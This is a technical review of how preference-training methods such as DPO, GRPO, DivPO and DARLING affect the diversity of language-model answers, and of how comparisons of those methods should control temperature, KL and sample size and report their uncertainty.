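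Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When a model's most frequent answer is the misconception, voting makes it more likely to be the final answer.

### When the ranking should stay the same

All of these re-rankings assume that the variety is useful. Asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, a model should give the same answer every time. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide tasks into eight types according to the variation a user would find meaningful:

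| Type of task | Example | Useful variation |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Different methods, same result |
| Open-ended problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
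| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different plots, styles or other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A gift for Mother's Day | Different views |

In a test of these distinctions, 22 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. When language models were given the type of task, their judgments had rank correlations of 0.90 or higher with those of people who had not seen the categories. The correlation for embedding distance was about 0.8. The study covered only 105 pairs and left out mathematics, but it supports using a diversity measure that fits the task.

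A standard diversity metric can count errors as improvements. Jain and colleagues found that high temperatures and general requests for diversity produced, on average, about two different answers in five samples to questions with one correct answer. At least one of the two must be wrong. When the prompt specified the kind of variation that suited the task, GPT-4o and two other commercial models consistently gave one answer to these questions and more varied answers to most other types.

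Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come largely from measuring both badly. When they scored GPT-4o's answers for varied vocabulary and used a general reward model for quality, more diversity came with much lower quality. With task-specific measures of both, the loss was negligible. However, the task-specific quality score used a five-point scale on which 4 meant "good" and 5 meant "very good", which may be too coarse to show small losses. The trade-off was also more noticeable for the open-weight models. This experiment varied the prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about training methods.

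Dhingra similarly argues that variation is a failure where the aim is factual accuracy or safety, and a success where the aim is creativity or fair representation. One answer can serve several of these aims. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same safe dosages and warnings about drug interactions every time, but may benefit from hearing about a range of treatments. A single diversity score for the whole answer would combine helpful variation with variation that could injure them.

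The comparison between KTO and GRPO depends on whether diversity is useful. If it is, neither method dominates, because KTO has the higher win rate and GRPO has the higher diversity. If diversity is irrelevant, KTO is better, provided that the gap in win rate is larger than the noise. If diversity is harmful, KTO is better on both measures.

For news summaries, where they value consistency, Karouzos and colleagues recommend using the teacher's data with an offline method. For creative or open-ended work, they recommend SFT on a mixture of data, and they consider GRPO the best compromise among the preference methods. The first recommendation fits their evidence, but the second extends results on news summaries to tasks such as story-writing, for which they measured neither win rate nor diversity.

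## Do methods built to keep diversity come out ahead?

None of the standard objectives for PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO includes a term for how much a model's answers differ from one another, so the losses of diversity described so far don't prove that better answers have to be more alike. A model can vary its answers without lowering its average reward if they all earn the same reward, but if the rewards differ, giving the weaker answers more often lowers the average.

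Several research groups have built training methods that account for diversity. These methods might beat standard DPO or GRPO on both quality and diversity, or they might only trade quality for diversity, which developers can already do by raising the sampling temperature.

### Choosing different preference pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes the pairs it learns from. The method, DivPO, samples many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. A setting called ρ determines the width of two bands, one at the top of the score range and one at the bottom. DivPO takes the most unusual answer in the top band as preferred and the most typical answer in the bottom band as rejected. An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the sample, or if another language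 model picks it out as unusual. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, an unusual answer with a score of 7.5 can be chosen over a common one with a score of 10. At ρ = 0, DivPO picks the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as DPO pipelines often do.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented a person 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, giving a first name, a city of birth and a job. Diversity is the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three. The DivPO results below used word frequency to find unusual answers:

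| Training | Diversity | Reward-model score | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed data | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| DivPO, fixed data | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
| DPO, fresh samples | 8.5% | 0.139 | 99.99% |
| DivPO, fresh samples | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

With fresh samples, DivPO was more than six times as diverse as DPO, but slightly fewer of its outputs were valid. However, the task had only one prompt, used for both training and testing. DivPO's training also favoured rare names, cities and jobs, which is almost exactly what the diversity score counts.

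On a second task, the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With sixteen answers per title and ρ = 30%, DivPO was 74.6% more diverse than DPO and scored 6.4% lower on quality. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the starting model's temperature, but neither gave more diversity than DivPO at the same quality. DivPO therefore offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality on this task.

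The advantage shrank when the starting model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories. At ρ = 1%, DivPO and DPO had the same quality score, and the DivPO stories contained about 709 different words, compared with about 708 for DPO. At ρ = 50%, the DivPO stories contained 921 different words but had the lowest quality of any method.

Later tests on NoveltyBench, which counts functionally different answers to open-ended prompts, were less favourable to DivPO. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, found that it did not meaningfully increase diversity in any of three models. They used their own version of the method, and *Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes another, which takes candidates from the top and bottom quarters of the scores and measures entropy instead of probability, so some differences may come from the implementation. But Li,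 Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Lanchantin, also found in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that DivPO lowered the count for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 5.28 to 4.34. DivPO's gains on personas and keywords do not seem to carry over to general prompts.

Samuel and colleagues' own method, ReDiPO, starts from a limitation of DivPO. If earlier training has almost eliminated an answer, sampling from the trained model will rarely find it. ReDiPO therefore draws sixteen answers from the base model as well as sixteen from the instruction-trained one. The instruction-trained model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe and poor ones. Each remaining answer gets a novelty score based on its closest neighbour in an embedding model:

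$$D(y_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

ReDiPO pairs only answers with similar reward scores, labels the more novel one as preferred, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in novelty. Ordinary DPO then trains on pairs that differ mainly in novelty. The average numbers of distinct answers on NoveltyBench were as follows:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
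|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

Samuel and colleagues also measured conversation quality, instruction following, win rate on difficult requests, and resistance to harmful requests. For Olmo and Llama, ReDiPO matched or beat standard DPO on every measure. For Qwen, it trailed DPO on two measures, but by much less than the margin of error.

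DPO was a weak baseline here, though. Across the three models, it improved only one of twelve quality and safety scores over the instruction-trained starting point. Relative to that starting point, ReDiPO gained diversity but lost some quality. For example, Llama's accuracy on instructions with checkable constraints fell from 74% to 68%. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Weighting variety separately

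Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changed the penalty instead of the data. The KL penalty combines two quantities. The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so a single β sets the weight of both. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, α:

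$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To find the optimum for one prompt, write the objective as a sum over answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

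$$r(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y) - \alpha + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ and taking the exponential gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Z$ collects the terms that are the same for every answer. Setting α = β recovers the standard optimum.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equally often. At β = 0.1, the standard optimum gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. With α = 1, soft preference learning gives it 80% of the time. If the reference model instead gives the preferred answer nine times as often as the other, soft preference learning multiplies the odds by $9^{0.1}$, or about 1.25, and gives the preferred answer 83% of the time.

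Matching people's preferences exactly is not always a good idea. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their training data, probably often because of random error. A model that reproduced this disagreement would reproduce the errors too. In practice, settings between the standard α = β and α = 1 worked best.

The new optimum is also the standard one with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α. This works like a temperature of α/β applied to whole answers instead of tokens. It preserves the answers' ranking by probability, which ordinary token temperature may not do. Quality can still fall, because nonsensical texts far outnumber sensible ones and flattening the distribution can raise their total probability. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as α rose, but most outputs still made sense at α/β = 11, whereas nearly all of DPO's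 outputs were incoherent at token temperatures above 1.5.

For the main comparison, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with soft preference learning, using β = 0.1 for both, and sampled sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. Soft preference learning had a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine plots, and a better one than DPO with sampling rules that drop unlikely tokens in six. These results support using soft preference learning to get more variety than DPO gives at a temperature of 1.0, but the method does not dominate DPO at that temperature. Unlike temperature, α has to be set before training, so trying another value requires another training run.

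There was a similar trade-off on mathematics problems. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, while soft preference learning did best on hard ones when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts on the hardest group of school mathematics problems, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

### Rewarding variety within a group

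GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so a reward can depend on how the answers compare with one another. Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, uses a classifier to sort the $n$ answers into classes with equivalent meanings. It then multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers that belong to different classes:

$$r_{\mathrm{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \frac{\text{number of answers outside } y_i\text{'s class}}{n - 1}$$

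If five of eight stories share a plot and the other three each have their own, the multiplier is 3/7 for stories with the shared plot and 1 for the others. A story with the shared plot and a quality score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.39, while one with a unique plot and a score of 0.5 gets 0.5. If all eight stories are equivalent, they all get zero, and the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

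Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 user prompts and compared DARLING with GRPO on quality alone:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate (Arena-Hard) | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
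| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

DARLING also led on the other three measures, so it beat GRPO on every measure at both sizes. It still had the better trade-off when Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature between 0.2 and 1.2. This is the clearest sign that GRPO's higher win rate does not require its loss of diversity. However, the diversity reward may not explain all of DARLING's advantage, because DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which the baseline apparently kept.

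Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Large Language Models via Determinantal Point Processes*, measured the variety of a group with a determinant. The ICLR conference accepted a later version as *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2026). Their method, DQO, puts the cosine similarities between $k$ answers into a table $L$ and maximises

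$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log \det L\right]$$

with a KL penalty as before. Here α is the weight on diversity. For two answers with cosine similarity $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated.

The determinant penalises clusters more heavily than average distance does. Four answers made up of two unrelated pairs of duplicates have an average distance of 0.67 out of 1, which looks fairly diverse, but their determinant is 0 because two of the answers are duplicates. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which would ruin training, so Chen and colleagues add 1 to every diagonal entry of the table. The logarithm is then 1.61 for four identical answers, 2.20 for the two pairs and 2.77 for four unrelated answers. The two pairs now score about halfway between identical and unrelated answers, so the practical version penalises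 clusters much less than the original formula.

Chen and colleagues compared DQO with GRPO on school mathematics and with PPO on summaries, stories and general instructions, using groups of four. They report that DQO had similar or better quality with one attempt, higher quality with up to ten, and higher scores on all six diversity metrics. It also had the better trade-off between quality and diversity when they varied the temperature. These results suggest that DQO dominates or nearly dominates its baselines, but they appear in charts, so the size of any small loss is hard to judge.

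### Splitting the reward into parts

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that many rewards are totals. A program's score, for example, may combine the results of several tests. Their method, VPO, keeps the components separate in a list $r(y)$ and trains the model to write a set $S$ of three answers in a single output. It scores the set by its best answer under random weights $w$, averaged over many draws:

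$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{y \in S} w^\top r(y)\right]$$

Suppose the reward has two parts, one for each half of a set of tests. One program passes only the first half, another passes only the second half, and a third passes 70% of each. A set of three copies of the third program scores 0.70, while a set with one copy of each scores 0.79, so VPO favours the mixed set.

A user who reads only one answer might not benefit from this diversity. If both halves of the tests count equally, a random program from the mixed set scores 0.57 on average, compared with 0.70 from the uniform set. This is a reason to expect the objective to produce worse results at pass@1. The best program in either set scores 0.70, so in this example the mixed set has no advantage with three attempts either. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that the practical benefit comes from exploration, because approaches that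 look weak early in training may lead to better solutions later.

The VPO experiments covered mazes, multi-step reasoning questions and software tool use, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The measure was the expected score of the best of $k$ answers, calculated from 30 answers to each prompt. VPO matched or beat the strongest baselines on this measure, and its lead grew with $k$. It also beat GRPO on pass@k in programming, using a 7-billion-parameter model and the same amount of training computation. The baselines included a version of GRPO that wrote several answers at once and another that used random weights, and neither change was enough by itself. VPO is therefore a good candidate for systems that search through many answers, but these results do not show that it consistently beats GRPO when only one answer is needed.

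### A comparison by other researchers

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and with their own variant of GRPO, called DGRPO, which rewards an answer's average embedding distance from the rest of its group. They then sampled 64 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts at a temperature of 1.0. A larger language model judged quality out of 100:

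| Method | Quality | Semantic diversity (×100) | Vendi score | Distinct answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.5 | 12.3 | 2.12 | 18.1 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 4.36 | 37.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 2.17 | 20.5 |

DGRPO doubled diversity but lost some quality, while DARLING improved quality and left diversity almost unchanged, so neither method was better on both. DARLING's result contradicts Li and colleagues less than it first appears to, because their 8-billion-parameter model was also only slightly more varied after DARLING than before it. DARLING compared so well with GRPO in their tests because GRPO had removed more than half of the model's distinct answers. Albalak and colleagues did not train a model with GRPO on quality alone, so their results can't show whether DARLING prevented a similar loss.

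The two methods treat quality differently, although Albalak and colleagues describe them as differing only in how they measure diversity. DGRPO converts the reward-model score into a value between 0 and 1 that is already above 0.99 at a score of 0, so further improvements add almost nothing to the reward. DARLING multiplies diversity by the raw score, so higher quality continues to increase the reward. The raw score can also be negative, in which case greater diversity lowers the reward. Training also ran for ten passes through the data with DARLING, compared with two with DGRPO. Any of these differences could explain why one method gained diversity and the other gained quality.

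The paper also proposes a rival to both methods, so the researchers had an interest in showing the limits of the existing ones. In their method, a second model writes a short creative hint before the main model answers. Even so, one of their simplest results bears on whether the trade-off is fixed. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B wrote the hints, semantic diversity rose from 12.3 to 20.6 and quality did not fall (91.7 against 90.5). The starting model could evidently give more varied answers of the same quality, although this required generating a hint each time.

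### Training on the metric

The main objection to these methods is that a model can learn to raise a diversity score without becoming more useful. If training rewards embedding distance, the model might vary its format or drift off topic. A high score on the same metric would then show only that the model had learned to raise it, so researchers need a different measure to find out whether users would notice more variety.

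Another experiment by Albalak and colleagues shows how this can happen. They added a reward for deviation, meaning distance from the starting model's answers to the same prompt, and increased DGRPO's group size from 8 to 64. As the group grew, deviation rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but the new answers became more alike, with distinct answers falling from 33.4 to 24.5. Quality also fell, from 77.3 to 69.1.

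The methods differ in how far their tests avoid this problem:

| Method | What training favours | Main measures in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Improbable answers or rare words | Different names, cities, jobs and words |
| ReDiPO | Embedding distance from the nearest answer | NoveltyBench's classifier |
| Soft preference learning | Entropy | Embedding distance and ratings by a language model |
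| DARLING | Membership of a rare class | NoveltyBench's classifier; pass@k in mathematics |
| DQO | Determinant of embedding similarities | Repeated word sequences and ratings by a language model |
| VPO | Best answer under random reward weights | Best of $k$ under GRPO's fixed weights; pass@k |

DivPO's own tests are the most open to the objection, and its gains disappeared on NoveltyBench. DARLING's tests are also open to it, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring. Li and colleagues' mathematics results are less open to it. They report that DARLING beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k, and superficial variety cannot satisfy an automatic check of the answer.

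ReDiPO, DQO and soft preference learning did well on measures that their training had not used. VPO did well on a harder test, because its main measure used the exact reward weights that GRPO had trained on. Albalak and colleagues scored diversity with a different embedding model from the one used in training, and DGRPO still showed a gain.

This evidence includes little human judgment. The diversity results come from automatic metrics and language-model judges, some of which were trained on human annotations. Samuel and colleagues used human raters, but only to check whether ReDiPO's rewriting step preserved the topic of the base model's answers. The step at least partly preserved the topic in 70% to 93% of the 30 examples checked for each model.

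## What should a comparison hold fixed and report?

Rafailov and colleagues argue for the KL penalty partly on the ground that it preserves diversity, but the main experiments in their DPO paper measure reward, distance from the reference model and win rate, not diversity. They therefore don't show whether DPO gives more varied answers than PPO. Results from studies that do compare the two methods' diversity will depend on settings that researchers often chose for other reasons.

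### What papers and leaderboards report

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, ran a large comparison of offline methods that has the same gap. Their own method, SimPO, does without a reference model by using the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods, including DPO, KTO and ORPO, from four starting models. They reported answer lengths, six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and three chat benchmarks, which worked as follows in 2024:

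| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo's answer | Win rate, with and without a correction for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | An early GPT-4's answer | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Nothing | Rating from 1 to 10 |

None of these scores compares two of a model's own answers. For Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Whatever the training method, a model decoded this way gives essentially the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so the results can't reveal a loss of per-input diversity. Across-input diversity would be easier to add, because a leaderboard run already produces hundreds of answers to different prompts and no further sampling is needed. Such a score might have revealed the template that Karouzos and colleagues' judge missed.

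AlpacaEval 2 is a precedent for adding a second number. It has a length-corrected win rate because judges can favour long answers, and the correction can change a ranking. In one of Meng and colleagues' settings, an offline method called CPO beat DPO by 28.8% to 24.9% on the ordinary win rate but lost by 23.8% to 26.8% on the corrected one.

The ORPO paper is an exception, since it has a diversity table of its own. Hong and colleagues sampled answers to 160 AlpacaEval prompts at a temperature of 1.0 and measured their average cosine similarity with an embedding model, Gemini Pro. Subtracting the similarities from 1 gives these diversity scores:

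| Model | Per-input diversity | Across-input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.199 | 0.398 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.109 | 0.483 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT then DPO | 0.111 | 0.434 |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 0.099 | 0.491 |

ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's, but its answers to different prompts were less alike. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO makes answers more specific to the instruction. The same-prompt result conflicts with later tests that compared the two methods at the same temperature, in which ORPO's semantic diversity was never lower than DPO's.

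The table is hard to use, though. It has no SFT or PPO row, and the DPO models went through an SFT stage that the ORPO models skipped. Hong and colleagues say the Llama 2 DPO model's outputs could not be evaluated on AlpacaEval, so its diversity score is a poor baseline. They call the measure lexical although it uses embeddings, and they give the number of answers per prompt as five in one place and eight in another. Their printed formula halves the sum over pairs where an average would double it, so its result can't exceed 0.25. They report similarities as high as 0.90, which must come from a different calculation, presumably the ordinary average.

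Su and colleagues found that "remote-clique" meant the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another, so a paper needs to print the formula it used as well as the metric's name. It also needs to name the embedding model.

More recent comparisons, such as those by Janiak and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues, do measure diversity. The claim that researchers under-report it is based on a few papers about offline methods and on researchers' own statements, not on a systematic count. For example, Janiak and colleagues write that no earlier study had systematically examined how specific methods affect diversity alongside goals such as safety and factuality.

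### Temperature and top-p

The sampling temperature can hide or reverse a difference in diversity between methods. On Reddit posts, the outputs of Janiak and colleagues' KTO model were slightly more varied than the SFT model's at a temperature of 0.1 (0.148 against 0.141) but less varied at 1.0 (0.346 against 0.370). The same reversal occurred on multi-step instructions. The small gaps at 0.1 may be noise, but a researcher who tested only that temperature would have missed KTO's loss of diversity at 1.0.

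Temperature also affects quality, more for some methods than for others. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts, DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons with human-written ones at a temperature of 0. PPO's best result was 57%, also at 0, and at high temperatures its win rate could fall to that of the original model before fine-tuning. DPO's win rate was much less sensitive to temperature, so the gap in quality between the two methods depends on the temperature used.

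A better comparison draws a curve for each method. Researchers would sample every model at several temperatures and plot win rate against diversity, with both measured on the same answers. Write $W_A(T)$ and $D_A(T)$ for method A's win rate and diversity at temperature $T$. To compare A with B at equal quality, choose a win rate $w$, find the temperatures $T_A$ and $T_B$ at which the two methods reach it, and calculate

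$$\Delta D(w) = D_A(T_A) - D_B(T_B), \qquad W_A(T_A) = W_B(T_B) = w$$

If $\Delta D(w)$ is positive at every win rate that both methods can reach, A offers the better trade-off. If it changes sign, the choice depends on how much quality the user needs.

The Olmo 3 study cites Verine and colleagues for the claim that raising the temperature may not restore diversity lost in training. In Jangra and Muresan's programming tests, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the Vendi score of correct programs by about 1, and raising it again to 1.2 added about 0.5. Both gains were small compared with the gap between the models and human programmers, and the weaker models wrote fewer correct programs as the temperature rose. The tests didn't compare these finished models with their base versions, so they show that temperature adds little variety, but not how much of the missing variety training had removed.

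Top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, can widen a diversity gap between models. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 before preference training, and 0.85, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.02 after it. With $p = 0.9$, top-p sampling keeps three tokens before training and two after it. This raises the chance that two draws match from 0.37 to 0.40 before training and from 0.73 to 0.81 after it. A paper should therefore state its top-p setting and preferably include one set of results without top-p.

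### The form of the request

A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Researchers often test a base model without a template and its trained versions with one, which mixes the effects of format and training. Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment showed that the format can matter a good deal. Meng and colleagues suspect that mismatched templates may also help explain why some of their models did worse at mathematics after preference training.

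Testing every checkpoint with and without the template would separate the two effects. The difference between successive checkpoints tested in the same format estimates the effect of training. Both sets of results need a win rate, because a trained model may write worse answers without the template it learned. The problem is smaller among methods that start from the same SFT checkpoint, since they all learned the same format.

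Another choice is whether to ask for answers one at a time or together. The prompting method in *Verbalized Sampling* asks for several answers at once, along with their probabilities. The model can then see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Jangra and Muresan tested this on three models, and also tried asking repeatedly for a solution different from the previous ones. The table gives the share of problems for which ten programs included matches for two human solutions with different general approaches:

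| Model | Separate requests | Verbalized sampling | Repeated requests for a different solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.2% | 50.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 34.1% | 31.3% | 44.1% |
| Phi-4 | 24.8% | 29.8% | 24.8% |

The small Gemma model scored higher than the large one with separate requests, but far lower with verbalized sampling. The small model averaged 3.3 correct programs when asked for ten at once, compared with 8.0 when asked for them separately, so it had fewer chances to match both solutions. Its lead with separate requests is uncertain, because the intervals overlap and the two models' scores cover different numbers of problems. Verbalized sampling raised the Vendi score by 0.38 to 4.13, depending on the model.

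A comparison of training methods should report diversity across separate requests as its main result, since this shows what people receive when they ask independently. It should also test requests for several answers at once, which show whether a model can still produce varied answers when asked to. If DPO reduced diversity only across separate requests, developers could recover some of it with a prompt, but if it reduced diversity in both tests, they would probably need to change the training.

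### Training each method fairly

The base model, SFT checkpoint and preference data should be the same for every method, because each of them can change diversity by itself. ORPO was designed to start from the base model, but Meng and colleagues found that it worked better when started from the same SFT checkpoint as the other methods. A comparison should run ORPO both ways, which would show how much of any difference in diversity comes from its loss and how much from skipping SFT.

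Giving every method the same settings isn't fair, however. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differed between methods and greatly affected the scores, so they searched four rates for each method. They also trained KTO with a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, from the one used in the original KTO experiments. They tried values of KTO's β only up to 0.1, while Janiak and colleagues used 0.5.

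Researchers should also state what they are tuning for. If they tune each method for win rate, the comparison shows how much diversity remains at that method's highest win rate. This is useful to a developer who will tune the same way, but the methods may end up at very different distances from the SFT model. In one of Meng and colleagues' settings, a smaller β gave a higher win rate even though the model moved further from its starting point. In others, a large β such as 10 worked better.

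Nor can β itself put the methods on a common scale, quite apart from the scale of the rewards. SimPO worked well with β between 2.0 and 2.5, but there it multiplies an average per token and penalises nothing for leaving the SFT model. Researchers can instead measure how far each trained model has moved from the SFT checkpoint by sampling $M$ answers from it and calculating

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_j\mid x_j)}, \qquad y_j\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_j)$$

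Researchers can train each method at several strengths and compare diversity at the same measured KL. Rafailov and colleagues compared reward in a similar way. They made 22 training runs across several methods, tested each model every 100 steps, and plotted reward against KL. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL value. Plotting diversity instead of reward would show how much diversity each method loses at each KL value.

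Researchers also have to measure KL the same way for every method. Rafailov and colleagues summed KL over the whole answer, so longer answers can accumulate more of it. Meng and colleagues measured it on preferred answers from a held-out dataset instead of the model's own outputs. Janiak and colleagues kept PPO's KL below 6 but describe no such limit for their other methods. Even models with the same KL can have changed in different ways. One may have stopped giving half the answers it used to give, while another may have adopted a new tone.

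Even with these precautions, a comparison on a single dataset can't settle the ranking. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no loss function is best in every setting, and the conflicting results for KTO support this. Repeating the comparison on a second preference dataset would be a better use of resources than adding a fourth or fifth diversity metric.

### Counting good answers

A comparison should report lexical and semantic scores separately, because Janiak and colleagues' average hid that the two moved in opposite directions. It should also report results separately for each type of task. For most factual questions, a higher diversity score means more errors, so an average that combined them with story prompts would be impossible to interpret. Dhingra points out, however, that even an apparently factual question can have more than one valid answer. The answer to "Who was the President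 of the United States in 2025?" is Joe Biden or Donald Trump, depending on the date.

Removing poor answers before measuring diversity leaves a different number of answers for each method. Jangra and Muresan note that the Vendi score depends on sample size, which gave an advantage to models with more correct programs than the human reference group. When they took 25 solutions from each, their best model with repeated requests reached 70.5% of the human score.

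Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in samples of different sizes, and their solution, rarefaction, also works here. Suppose $n$ answers pass the filter and $n_c$ of them belong to class $c$. The expected number of different classes in a random group of $m$ answers is

$$E_m = \sum_c \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-n_c}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right]$$

Each term is the chance that at least one answer in the group belongs to that class, which is the same reasoning used in the pass@k estimator. If method A produces twelve good answers out of sixteen, in classes of 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and method B produces only four, all different, then A has five distinct good answers and B has four. But four good answers drawn at random from A contain about 2.7 classes on average, compared with four for B.

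Someone who asks sixteen times and discards the failures gets more distinct good answers from A, but the matched figure, which shows how varied a method's good answers are, favours B. Papers that filter for quality should therefore report the number of distinct good answers from a fixed number of attempts, the share of attempts that passed, and the matched figure.

### How certain is the difference?

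Janiak and colleagues resampled their prompts 1,000 times to compute intervals for the judge's scores, and the same procedure works for diversity. The first step is to subtract method B's per-input diversity from method A's for each prompt. Each repetition then draws as many prompts as the test contains, with replacement, and averages their differences. The middle 95% of the 1,000 averages forms the interval. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt removes the variation caused by some prompts allowing more answers than others. The answers to each prompt have to stay together, because treating 8,000 answers to 500 prompts as independent would make the interval too narrow.

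Intervals for across-input diversity need more care because drawing prompts with replacement duplicates answers, which makes the collection look less varied. Researchers can avoid the duplicates by drawing smaller samples without replacement, but they then have to adjust the interval for the smaller sample size.

Resampling prompts can't show what would have happened if the training had run again. If runs of each method have a standard deviation of $s_{\mathrm{run}}$, and the differences between the methods have a standard deviation of $s_d$ across prompts, the standard error with $R$ runs per method and $N$ prompts is roughly

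$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2s_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{s_d^2}{N}}$$

If $s_{\mathrm{run}}$ were 0.02 and $s_d$ were 0.10 (invented values), one run of each method with 500 prompts would give a standard error of 0.029. Using 5,000 prompts would lower it only to 0.028, but training each method five times with the original 500 prompts would lower it to 0.013. A single pair of runs could therefore show a difference of 0.03 even if the methods were equally diverse on average.

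### A specimen results table

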